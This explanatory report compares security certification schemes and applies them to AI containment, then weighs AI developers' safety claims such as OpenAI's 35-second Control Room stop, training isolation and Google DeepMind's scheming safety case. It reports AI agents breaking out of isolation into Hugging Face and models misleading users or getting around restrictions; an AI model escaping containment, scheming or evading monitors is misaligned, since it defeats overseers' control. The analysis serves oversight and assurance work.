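One of these controls requires a system to block network traffic by default and allow it only by exception. An assessor of cluster C might find that every machine tested blocks traffic by default and mark that statement "satisfied". If nobody can show who approved two of the exceptions, the assessor would mark the statement about exceptions "other than satisfied".

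Assessors record "other than satisfied" both when a control has failed and when they could not get enough information to decide. The statement about the control is false in the first case but only unproven in the second, so a reader counting these findings has to read the comments to tell them apart. A finding of "satisfied" can come from a basic, focused or comprehensive assessment, so it could follow either a basic look at the firewall documents or a comprehensive test of the firewall.

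Open weaknesses go into a *plan of action and milestones*, which gives the planned remedy, resources and dates for each. The agency doesn't have to close every item before it uses the system. A senior official, called the authorising official, reads the findings and the plan and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This decision can't be delegated. The weaknesses stay in the plan after the official accepts the risk.

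This serves much the same purpose as the defeater card for the shared services, which records an owner, a date and who accepted the risk. Its obvious weakness is that a team can postpone the date repeatedly. The delay is visible if the plan shows the original date beside the current one.

### SOC 2: exceptions, opinions and absent suppliers

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's report on a service company, such as a cloud host or a payroll provider. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the rules. The company's managers describe their system and assert that its controls meet a set of criteria. The criteria always include security, and the company can add others, such as availability and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the description and the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers how well the controls operated over a period, often six to twelve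 months.

A Type 2 report lists the auditor's tests and results, with failures recorded as *exceptions*. Suppose a control requires the company to remove a departing employee's access within one day. The auditor samples 25 people who left and finds one who kept access for nine days. The auditor records the exception and judges how much it matters. If another control would have stopped the person from logging in, the auditor may still give an *unqualified* (clean) overall opinion, so a report with a clean opinion can contain exceptions.

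If the problem is serious but confined to part of the system, the auditor gives a *qualified* opinion, which is favorable except for that problem. If the problems are serious and widespread, the auditor gives an *adverse* opinion. An auditor who lacks sufficient evidence can issue a *disclaimer of opinion*, which is roughly the closest any of these schemes comes to an official verdict of "unproven".

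If an auditor finds no exceptions in 25 randomly chosen cases, the formula for clean test runs gives a 95% upper bound of about 11% on the exception rate. The sample alone therefore can't rule out that one departing employee in ten kept access, though the auditor has other reasons for confidence, such as knowledge of how the control works.

A company that rents its computers from a supplier can use the *carve-out method*, which leaves the supplier's controls out of the description and the audit. The report then lists the controls that the company assumes its supplier has. Under the *inclusive method*, the auditor also tests the supplier's relevant controls. Reports can also list controls that customers must operate themselves. If the imaginary developer rented its shared services from a supplier and carved the supplier out, the audit would not test the claim that worries its reviewers most,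 and the report would include it only as an assumption.

SOC 2 examinations provide *reasonable assurance*, which is a high level of assurance but not a guarantee. The auditor gathers enough evidence to state a positive opinion, for example that the controls operated effectively throughout the period. In a *limited assurance* engagement, the auditor does less work and reports that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the statement under review is materially wrong. As with a red team's clean result, the value of this conclusion depends on how likely the auditor was to notice a problem.

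| Scheme | Verdict | Where the conditions are | Where the remaining weaknesses are | What assessors may not have checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | Pass or fail for a stated target | Security target and user guidance | Residual vulnerabilities, as far as evaluators noted them | The environment, the rest of the product and stronger attackers |
| FIPS 140-3 | Validated module | Caveats, approved mode and tested environments | No list of open weaknesses | Vendor-affirmed environments and the product around the module |
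| NIST SP 800-53A | "Satisfied" or "other than satisfied" for each statement | Depth and coverage of the assessment | Findings, then the plan of action | Controls outside the assessment plan |
| SOC 2 | Unqualified, qualified or adverse opinion, or a disclaimer | System description, period and customers' duties | Exceptions in the test results | Carved-out suppliers and cases outside the sample |

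Of these four, only the US government process includes a named person's decision to accept the remaining risk. Common Criteria explicitly leaves the decision to operate a product to somebody else, who can use the evaluation as one input.

### EUCLEAK

A weakness can survive years of repeated certification. In 2024 the security company NinjaLab disclosed EUCLEAK, a flaw in a cryptographic library from Infineon, one of the biggest makers of security chips. An attacker with physical access, expensive equipment and technical skill could use it to extract a secret key. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest level.

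If the 80 evaluations were independent and each had the same chance *q* of finding the flaw, the chance that all of them missed it would be (1 − *q*)⁸⁰. That falls below 5% once *q* exceeds about 3.7%, so on these assumptions each evaluation had only a small chance of finding the flaw.

The evaluations were probably far from independent, however. Common Criteria allows evaluators of a product to rely on an earlier evaluation of a component inside it, because checking everything again would be expensive. If only four teams had analysed this part of the library themselves, the same calculation would allow *q* to be as high as 53%. The public record doesn't show how many did. A chip that has been through 80 evaluations may therefore have been analysed only a handful of times, with many of the evaluations relying on those analyses.

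EUCLEAK is also a poor basis for estimating how much certification achieves overall. It became public because evaluators missed it, while flaws that evaluators find and vendors fix before the certificate is issued rarely do. EUCLEAK does refute the claim that chips with these certificates withstand every attacker at the stated level.

Other claims about the same products still held. The affected YubiKeys, small devices that people use to log in to websites, are meant mainly to protect against phishing. The attack requires physical access to the device, which a remote attacker who sends fake login pages does not have. NinjaLab advised that using an affected key was still safer than using none.

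At the time of the disclosure, Infineon had a patch, but to NinjaLab's knowledge it had not yet passed a Common Criteria evaluation, so only the flawed version was certified. Because a certificate applies to a specific version, buyers who insist on certified products may have to wait for the safer one. BSI later issued three new certificates for Infineon chips with updated software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. BSI told the outlet that some other products could also be updated, while owners of the rest might have to manage the risk in other ways.

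### Matching 5,356 certificates to known flaws

To find out how often certified products turn out to be vulnerable, Janovsky and colleagues collected the public records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates. Their software extracted product names and versions from the records and matched them to entries in the National Vulnerability Database, a US government list of publicly known flaws. Two of the researchers independently reviewed the matches for 100 certificates and judged 89% of them correct.

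The software linked at least one known vulnerability to 362 of the 5,356 certificates (88 active and 274 archived), or about 7%. But it could match only 684 certificates to any product entry in the database, and the 362 make up 53% of those. Neither percentage is a good estimate of how many certified products have flaws. The 7% figure counts every product without a database entry as having no vulnerability. The 53% figure is probably too high, because products are more likely to get an entry once somebody has reported a flaw in them.

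About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the certification date. The other 41% were already public by then, but evaluators did not necessarily miss them. A vendor might have patched the certified version, or the flaw might have been in a part outside the target of evaluation. The certification documents don't record whether a patch had been applied, so an outsider can't distinguish these cases from vulnerabilities that evaluators missed.

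The researchers also used rank correlation, which runs from −1 to +1, to examine whether products evaluated at higher, more demanding levels had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities. A negative value means that they tended to.

| Evaluation requirement | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall evaluation assurance level | −0.02 | −0.28 |
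| Vulnerability assessment | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Scope of configuration management | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Procedures for fixing flaws | +0.06 | +0.14 |

The number of vulnerabilities barely changed with the level of scrutiny, but severity was more clearly related to it. Janovsky and colleagues call this correlation (−0.35) strong, which seems generous, because its square implies that the level accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the severity ranks. Vendors with good procedures for fixing flaws may also be better at reporting them, which could explain the counterintuitive result in the last row.

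These results do not show that certification causes products to have less severe flaws. Vendors who pay for a demanding evaluation may have been more careful to begin with, and the study has no comparison group of similar uncertified products. Popular products also attract more researchers and so accumulate more known flaws. The matching software counts flaws anywhere in the product, including those outside the target of evaluation. The study's justification, that users expect the whole product to be secure, is reasonable.

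The study is least informative about smartcards, which often undergo the most demanding evaluations. The researchers found only two distinct smartcard vulnerabilities, affecting 23 certificates. This low count is little evidence of how secure smartcards are, because the industry doesn't normally report flaws to the database. The researchers left smartcards out of the rest of the analysis for the same reason.

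Their most useful finding for writers of assurance cases may concern minor changes to certified products, which vendors can make without a new evaluation. The team read 25 such updates for products in which a vulnerability had appeared after certification. One update left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the instructions to keep it switched off. Another, three years after certification, fixed three flaws that had been public before the certificate was issued. Several described a vulnerability as outside the target of evaluation but gave the reasons only in a confidential document. These judgments may all have been correct, but customers could not check them.

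References between certificates can also show which products depend on a faulty component. In 2017 a flaw called ROCA was found in another Infineon library. A memo to EU states in June named two affected certificates, but Estonia's identity cards used the same library on a different certified chip, so the Estonian government could not tell from the memo that its cards were affected. It found out in early September, shortly before an election in which people could vote with those cards. Janovsky and colleagues later used their software to find 119 certificates that referred to the vulnerable ones. An assurance case for an AI cluster needs the same kind of record, so that when a flaw is found in a package store, assessors can reopen every claim that depends on it.

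### Assurance levels for AI audits

AI has no equivalent of Common Criteria yet. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors verify developers' safety and security claims, with deep access to confidential information. The auditors would attach one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to their conclusions.

The levels describe how much the auditors had to take on trust. At the lower levels, they rely more on information from the company, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. At higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the company's systems, processes and risks as a whole. At AAL-4, they could rule out materially significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as the starting point for frontier AI. They want the most advanced developers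 to reach AAL-2 soon, but say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

So an auditor who works at AAL-1 today relies on an important, unverified assumption that the company has been honest and complete in what it handed over. A report could state this assumption in one line, much as a security target states that administrators are not malicious. The line would matter most for negative findings, because "We saw no record of a connection to the internet" is much weaker evidence if the company chose which records the auditors saw.

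People may well misread AALs as they misread EALs. A high AAL would mean that the audit was thorough, but thorough auditors can still conclude that a company's containment is poor. "Audited at AAL-2" would therefore be incomplete, like "we tested the isolation". Brundage and colleagues want every report to give the audit's scope, level, conclusions and reasoning. This would help if companies quoted more than the level.

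The older schemes suit AI poorly where they depend on a stable product. A year-long evaluation is of little use for a model that changes every week. Under the AAL proposal, each finding would include its assumptions and conditions of validity, and would lapse automatically when an important assumption stopped being true. Auditors would examine governance and other matters that change slowly at intervals, review major changes when they happen, and monitor things like configuration automatically.

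It may also make sense to certify different parts in different ways. The isolation software changes much less often than the model, so a conventional evaluation could cover it at a stated attack potential. The claim that M is below that attack potential needs frequent testing, and a certificate for it would probably be out of date soon after it was issued.

Vendors pay the laboratories that evaluate their products, and Janovsky and colleagues argue that this gives the laboratories an incentive to pass products that should fail. The same problem can easily arise in AI audits. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that people wait before moving between audit and industry jobs, and they call for urgent work on other ways of paying for audits. They also want a body that supervises auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. These safeguards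 matter for both voluntary and legally required audits.

### What an AI company's security certificate leaves open

The certificates that AI companies can show customers today were not designed to show whether an AI system has a particular security property. One of the best known is for ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for how an organisation manages information security. According to Common Criteria, the standard has requirements for establishing, maintaining and continually improving a management system, including the specification of controls. A certificate shows that an outside body found such a system in place, meaning that the company assesses its risks, chooses controls and reviews how they work. Because the certificate is evidence about process, a company could hold one honestly while a machine in its training cluster had an open connection.

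The scope of the certificate may exclude that cluster altogether. Customers mostly want to know whether their data is safe, so a company has good commercial reasons to start by certifying the service that handles customer data. The threat model may also omit attempts by the company's own model to get out. A conventional security programme covers outsiders who break in and employees who leak, and the risk assessment includes escape by the model only if the company adds it. Containment falls under two of the four risk categories in Brundage and colleagues' proposal, information security and unintended behaviour by the AI system.

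If the imaginary developer had a Type 2 SOC 2 report that covered cluster C and gave a clean opinion, the report would add limited evidence to the file.

| Sub-claim | What the SOC 2 report could add | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| The isolation software blocks every specified kind of connection | Evidence that staff install updates and review firewall rules | An attack on the current version by skilled testers |
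| Every machine has the designed configuration | A sample showing that staff approve and record changes | The settings of the other 100 machines |
| No shared service offers a route to the internet | A description of the services, perhaps without the suppliers' | Tests of the running services |
| Staff notice any breach within 30 minutes | A sample of past alerts and how staff handled them | Better monitoring, because one drill has already failed |
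| Staff can stop the run | A procedure and records of drills | A drill in which the automatic stop fails |

The second row shows where such a report helps most. An auditor's evidence that staff follow the procedure for changes makes it more plausible that the settings have not changed since the developer recorded them. Without that evidence, the developer would have to ask readers to assume this.

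To avoid misunderstanding, a company could publish a sentence beside the logo: "The audit covered cluster C from January to June, excluded our network supplier, and did not test whether a model could open an outside connection." This would take almost no work, because all three facts are already in the report or follow from its list of tests.

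## What AI developers state in their own safety and security documents

Most of what the public knows about the security of advanced AI systems comes from the companies that build them. These companies publish several kinds of document, and each kind tends to contain a different sort of statement.

| Document | Purpose | Typical statement | What the statement is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | To set out in advance which abilities would be dangerous and what the company would then do | "We will not release a model above this level without strong safeguards" | A promise |
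| System card | To report tests of one model, usually when it is released | "The model solved 12 of 40 exercises" | A result |
| Risk report | To judge how much risk the company's models pose overall | "The risk is low" | A conclusion |
| Security post | To describe protections or an incident | "We have added a second barrier" | A measure or an event |

Companies' safety frameworks have much in common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists shared elements, including conditions for halting development, rules on when to test models, and plans for oversight by boards or outsiders. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two capability thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the company must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before releasing it. A model with Critical capability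 could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, so the safeguards must also be in place during development.

Whether safeguards are sufficient is partly a matter of judgement. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. Readers can learn from this who will decide, but can't predict the decision.

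One company can also have several frameworks. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 with its legal duties in mind, also has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control. Someone who checks only the Preparedness Framework may therefore miss OpenAI's rule on loss of control.

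System cards contain more evidence than the other documents, although it is mostly about tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, describes the cards for its GPT-6.2 models. They report whether the models get around restrictions, mislead users, take destructive actions or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. The company also compared test results with real use. Contrary to what most people would expect, it found that models which often reason about what a test measures respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use.

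If the ranking of models in the test carries over to real use, a developer has grounds to claim that a new model respects warnings more often than the old one. It has much weaker grounds to claim that the new model respects warnings 98% of the time, because the rate in real use can differ from the rate in the test.

### OpenAI's rules for training, August to November 2026

OpenAI changed its rules for training several times in the months after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In August it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it now required "stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout all of training". Aligned behaviour means acting as the developer intends. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it gathered this evidence from smaller runs. Outsiders could not tell how much stronger the evidence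 had to be, because they did not know what level OpenAI required before or after the change.

OpenAI's guidelines, published at the end of September, were more specific. They call for structured safety documentation before a frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, and they give senior reviewers a veto. The Safety Advisory Group has less power under the Preparedness Framework, because leaders can reject its advice. The Indian Express reported that the guidelines also recommend storing records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter, limiting how often a model may recognise that it is being tested, and automatically pausing an affected run before it causes harm.

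Most of these statements are recommendations for developers. OpenAI recommended automatic pauses in its guidelines little more than a week after its own automatic stop had failed, so the guidelines did not accurately describe its systems. They also cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside the company or by customers.

OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration in that post, partly because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody predicted. Six weeks later it introduced Control Room, a central system for authorising and stopping research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now be linked to an approved safety case. The requirement is welcome, but "safety case" probably means something different here than in the post. A nuclear operator can spend years on a safety case, while a document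 that researchers must have before they start an experiment is probably much shorter or covers many experiments at once. Outsiders also can't tell from the requirement alone how much evidence an approved case contains.

OpenAI's post of 18 November then described its protections from training to release. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, summarises the post. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Employees then start using the model for ordinary work, where it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a big change in risk. Before employees start using the model this way, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easily people can monitor it, and afterwards it relies more on those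 two properties. When customers get the model, OpenAI also investigates suspicious accounts.

OpenAI's best-known statement about containment is that it trains frontier models without live internet access. This statement applies to a model only until employees start using the model, which happens before the public release.

### What the 35-second claim covers

OpenAI says that Control Room can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds. Each job has an identity number, which it sends with every request for model output to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission, and rejects the request if a monitor or a researcher has used Control Room to stop the job. To cope with the volume of requests, the engine stores Control Room's recent answers for a short time, which causes the delay. If Control Room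 itself breaks down, the engine rejects every request.

With this design, the stop does not depend on any of the researchers' programs working properly, which is an advantage because researchers write many different programs and change them often.

The 35-second limit starts when Control Room receives the order. It doesn't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide to stop the job, so a company that needed an hour to decide could still meet it.

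The claim is also about model output. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the research process may keep running after it loses permission to use the model. An assurance case that claims nothing the model started is still running therefore needs evidence about the processes as well as evidence that the model has stopped producing output.

Whether 35 seconds is fast enough to stop a job depends on how many agents it uses. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem. If each agent took one action every ten seconds, 10,000 agents would take 35,000 actions before the stop took effect, while a single agent would take three or four.

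CIOL adds that OpenAI has not published independent measurements of the system under different conditions, or figures for how often it has stopped a job and how often the alarm was false. The engineering explanation makes the claim plausible, but OpenAI could demonstrate it by publishing the slowest time from many drills, including some under heavy load.

### Anthropic's risk reports and excluded attackers

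Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. Under the new version, it publishes Risk Reports every few months. These reports are supposed to bring together what its models can do, how they might cause serious harm and which protections are in place, and then judge the overall risk. A Risk Report is closer in structure to an assurance case than a system card is, because a system card can list test results without an argument that connects them to a conclusion.

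In 2025 Anthropic published a *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* on the risk that its models might act against the company's intentions and contribute to a later catastrophe. It concluded, without giving a number, that the risk was very low but not entirely negligible. Readers can follow the report's argument and dispute particular steps.

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's set of measures against the theft of a model's weights and against misuse of the model to make weapons. In its May 2025 report on these measures, Anthropic named the attackers that the security standard was not meant to stop, including state-sponsored groups that target the company specifically, the few other groups with comparable resources, and sophisticated insiders.

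Readers learn more from this exclusion than from a statement that security is "robust". A customer can see that the claim covers criminals, and a government can see that it doesn't cover rival intelligence services. But Anthropic changed the policy to exclude sophisticated insiders only shortly before it put the protections into effect. That change made the claim easier to meet without improving security against those insiders.

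Naming the attackers also helps readers notice when a security claim is out of date. If model weights become valuable enough that more governments try to steal them, and the claim excludes those governments, the same measures will protect against a smaller share of the likely attackers.

### Statements from three developers

The next table applies the labels from the imaginary developer's file to real statements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The OpenAI statements come from the November post, as summarised by 日本時事新聞. The Anthropic statements come from the ASL-3 report and the pilot risk report. One Google DeepMind statement comes from its safety framework, as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), and the other comes from Google's 2025 technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models.

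The extra label "claimed only" marks an unproven statement for which the document gives no evidence. Some of these statements may be true.

| Developer | Statement, in short | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Isolation alone does not contain highly capable models | Demonstrated | One escape is enough to show it, and the July incident was an escape |
| OpenAI | Monitoring noticed the September breach within 15 minutes | Demonstrated for that breach | OpenAI gives a timeline, which readers have to trust |
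| OpenAI | Staff or software monitor all use of frontier models in research | Claimed only | OpenAI describes the coverage without measuring it |
| OpenAI | Control Room stops model output within 35 seconds | Claimed only | OpenAI explains the mechanism but gives no test results |
| OpenAI | Two independent layers now block the route used in September | Claimed only | Independence needs evidence that one fault cannot disable both layers |
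| OpenAI | If one layer of protection fails, others prevent or limit the harm, or allow staff to step in | Unproven | In September an alert followed the breach, but the run went on for hours |
| OpenAI | The company will stop training or hold back a release if the evidence is too weak | Unproven | It has paused after incidents, which is not quite the same situation |
| Anthropic | The ASL-3 measures protect the weights against the attackers in scope | Unproven | A description of controls does not show that they withstand those attackers |
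| Anthropic | It cannot rule out that Claude Opus 4 needs ASL-3 protections | Unproven, as Anthropic acknowledges | The statement leaves open whether the model is over the threshold |
| Anthropic | The risk of sabotage is very low | Unproven | The argument relies partly on judgement, and "very low" has no stated limit |
| Google DeepMind | Suitable governance bodies will review and approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold | Claimed only | It is a promise, and "and/or" in the list of bodies leaves open which must approve |
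| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the framework's critical capability levels | Unproven as worded | Tests support it, but readers also need evidence that the tests would reveal the capability |

Both demonstrated statements are about failures. Failures are much easier to demonstrate than security, so these statements don't show that OpenAI's protections are worse than anyone else's. A company that publishes its incidents will often have more demonstrated statements about failures than one that doesn't, so counting labels would be a misleading way to rank the three companies.

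A claim's label also depends on its wording. OpenAI could demonstrate the claim about 35 seconds by publishing the results of drills. If Google DeepMind claimed only that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below a stated level on stated exercises, its published results would probably be enough to demonstrate that. No amount of testing would establish the general claim about layers of protection, because it covers every way a layer might fail.

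### "Designed to", "consistent with" and "cannot rule out"

OpenAI writes that it has designed its layers of protection so that if one fails, others still help. Like "we isolate the environment", this statement would be true even if the system failed. "Designed to" is the right phrase for an untested system, but a document about a system in use should also describe how that system has performed.

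The phrase "consistent with" can be even weaker. Suppose the imaginary developer writes that its traffic logs are consistent with no code having connected to the internet. Empty logs would fit that claim, but a recorder that was switched off would also leave them empty. The developer should also state how likely a connection would have been to appear in the logs.

When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections, it said it had not determined that Claude Opus 4 was over the relevant threshold for help with weapons. It applied the stricter protections as a precaution because it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. This follows the rule that a system counts as unsafe until somebody shows otherwise. Readers often worry too much about the phrase "cannot rule out", and sometimes too little, because it can describe a model with a 2% chance of being over the threshold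 or one with a 70% chance.

The phrase could also describe either a company that ran thorough tests with mixed results or one that ran out of time. OpenAI's August statement was a little more informative, since it reported preliminary evidence that its Astra model might meet the Critical threshold. A better report would give the test results, state what result would have ruled the capability out, and explain why the company did not obtain it.

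A claim of "low risk" needs to specify an outcome, a period and a point of comparison. A company might mean that serious harm is unlikely this year, that its model adds little to an existing danger, or that its model is no worse than a competitor's. One of these can be true while another is false. For example, if five companies each release a model that is only slightly more dangerous than the last one on the market, each can call its added risk low while the total risk keeps rising.

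### How people read "very unlikely"

The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues have studied the effects of expressing probabilities in words in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that summarises climate science. The panel uses a published scale on which, for example, "very likely" means a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" one below 10%.

In an experiment published in 2009, Budescu, Broomell and Por gave members of the public sentences from a report by the panel and asked what probabilities they thought the panel meant. For both "very likely" and "very unlikely", the answers were closer to 50% than the panel's scale specified. Many people misread the terms this way even when they could look up the scale. Their answers also varied with their political views and their beliefs about climate change.

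The researchers also tried putting the numbers beside the words, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)", which brought people's answers closer to the intended range. Budescu, Por and colleagues found the same pattern in 2014 in a much larger study across 24 countries and many languages.

People interpret words like "very low" differently, partly because of their existing opinions, and this lesson applies fairly well to AI developers' documents. A reader who trusts a company may take "very low" to mean one in a million, while a reader who doesn't may take it to mean one in twenty. The tendency to read such words as closer to 50% than intended doesn't necessarily help the developer, since it could make readers think a risk is higher than the author meant.

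The size of the effect is less applicable to AI risk reports. Budescu and colleagues could measure errors because the climate panel had defined its terms. AI developers mostly haven't defined theirs, so a reader's interpretation of "very low" can't be checked against a stated meaning. The participants were also members of the public, whereas many readers of a risk report are regulators or specialists, who may interpret the terms more accurately or may only be more confident.

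Catastrophic risks also lie at the low end of the probability scale, where the same wording can cover very different risks. Two readers could agree that a risk is "very low" even if one takes that to mean 5% a year and the other 0.1%. If the risk stays the same and the years are independent, the first expects a 40% chance of a catastrophe within ten years and the second about 1%.

Developers could easily adopt the remedy from the experiments by writing, for example, "very low (we judge it to be below 0.1% over the next year)". It is fair to object to a figure such as "0.083%", because nobody has the data for it and it may look more precise than it is. A rough upper limit is different, because a developer that writes "very low" must have some limit in mind, and stating it lets readers check whether the evidence could support it. A company that can't say whether it means 5% or 0.1% would do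 better to write that it doesn't know.

### Scores for twelve safety frameworks

In a December 2025 study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

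The criteria fall into four groups. The "peer ceiling" in the table is the score a hypothetical company would get if it matched the best of the twelve companies on each criterion.

| Group | What the researchers looked for | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Known risks, a search for unknown ones, and models of how harm could happen | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | A stated limit on acceptable risk, and measurable thresholds based on it | 17% | 39% |
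| Risk treatment | Safeguards specified in advance, and checks that they keep working | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who checks, and what the public learns | 20% | 75% |

In the second group, the ideal is a chain of explicit commitments. A company states the maximum risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity, then chooses a measure of danger and a measure of protection and links them. The imaginary developer might write that if M solves 20% of a set of hacking exercises, training will stop unless cluster C first withstands a two-week attack by a team of stated skill. It would also need to explain why this pair of numbers keeps the risk below the limit. All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms.

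A company that matched its best-scoring peer on each of the 65 criteria would score 54%, three times the median. The gap between this ceiling and the median is widest in governance, where improvement requires no new science. If the four groups of criteria count equally, as the figures suggest, a company with median scores could raise its total from about 18% to about 32%, almost the highest score in the study, by copying its peers' best governance practices. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described in any detail a role like that of a chief risk officer.

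Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies kept discretion over important decisions, such as pausing development, by using phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate". Similar wording appears in newer documents. In the November post, OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group *may* check decisions at each stage and that the company discloses safeguard failures where possible and appropriate. It would be hard to show that OpenAI had broken either commitment.

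The scores have limits that the researchers acknowledge. They measure whether a commitment is on paper, so a company with careless engineers and a well-written document could score higher than one with careful engineers and a short document. The scoring also involves judgement, though the researchers published their reasons and supporting quotations for all 780 combinations of company and criterion so others can check them. The benchmark comes from an earlier paper led by one of the study's co-authors, so it was unlikely to favour companies with a different idea of what risk management should involve. Some of the documents have also changed since the study, and Anthropic now has a different framework.

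Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that rigorous standards could take decades, so companies should publish rough ones early and keep improving them, as they do with their products. He suggested that critics spend less time on the lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they list open questions and eventually resolve them.

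Stelling and colleagues partly agree, since they think the frameworks work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold a company to account. But their findings make Karnofsky's test hard to apply. Some companies weakened commitments between versions without a clear explanation, and an outsider who sees only the new wording can't tell whether the company learned something or just found the old rule inconvenient. A dated list of changes, with a reason for each, would settle many of these cases with very little effort. The argument for roughness also weakens with time, because a first attempt from 2023 deserved more patience than its fourth revision does, particularly now that several laws refer to these frameworks.

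### Evidence that developers keep to themselves

Developers have good reasons to withhold some of the evidence behind their claims. A full list of the flaws testers found would help attackers. Records of how people use a model may contain private information. If a company publishes its test questions, later models may be trained on them, which would make the test useless. Companies also worry about competitors. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI promised in November 2026 to publish its models' progress on perplexity, a statistical measure of how well a model predicts text, even though the figure is competitively sensitive.

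None of these reasons explains everything that companies leave out. Publishing how many times Control Room has stopped a job, or how many of the alarms were false, would hardly help anyone attack it.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came out in September 2026 with six reports of worrying behaviour from the previous six months. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. This is better than leaving the choice to a press office, but six reports chosen by the company can't show how often such behaviour occurs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, has counted 80 incidents, though the two counts may use different definitions. OpenAI could make its count easier to interpret by stating how many incidents it considered and how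 many it decided not to publish.

When evidence has to stay private, a developer can still say that it exists, what kind it is and who has seen it. The imaginary developer's public statement about its red-team test might read: "The full report describes two successful attacks and the repairs. Engineers at two outside companies have read all of it except annex B, which names flaws in other people's software. We paid both companies." The public still can't check the result, but a false statement could be exposed, because the engineers would know it was false and a regulator would know which document to ask for.

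Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, agreed terms with OpenAI in November 2026 on what Apollo's reports may disclose. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reproduces them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. If Apollo learns something only from talking to employees, it can publish it only after OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal and how it limits what Apollo can conclude.

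A developer could follow the same practice in its own documents by marking each gap where it occurs. "We tested the shared services; the results are confidential" and "we have not tested the shared services" both leave a reader without test results, but a regulator who reads the first can request them, while the developer's own director can learn from the second that no results exist yet.

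## What outside reviewers find in AI safety cases

When a developer says its evidence is confidential, someone outside the company has to ask for it and judge it. Outside reviewers have published detailed assessments of safety arguments by Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's argument had little more than its published documents, while METR read Anthropic's unredacted reports and could question its staff.

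### Google DeepMind's argument about scheming

In May 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case about *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming, whatever its aims, rather than that it has no unintended aims, which would be very hard to prove.

The argument has two branches:

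1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both the stealth of a top human and basic situational awareness, meaning that it knows facts about itself and its surroundings and can use them.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If H stands for "the model can cause severe harm", S for stealth and A for awareness, the logic is:

H → (S and A)
not S, or not A
therefore not H

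This argument is valid. The "or" also gives the developer some protection against mistakes, because if the stealth tests are misleading, the awareness tests can still support the conclusion. But this works only if the first branch is true. If a model could cause severe harm with stealth alone, evidence that it lacks awareness would not rule out that harm.

As evidence for the second branch, Google DeepMind used five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. All of them are proxy tests.

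### The review of April 2026

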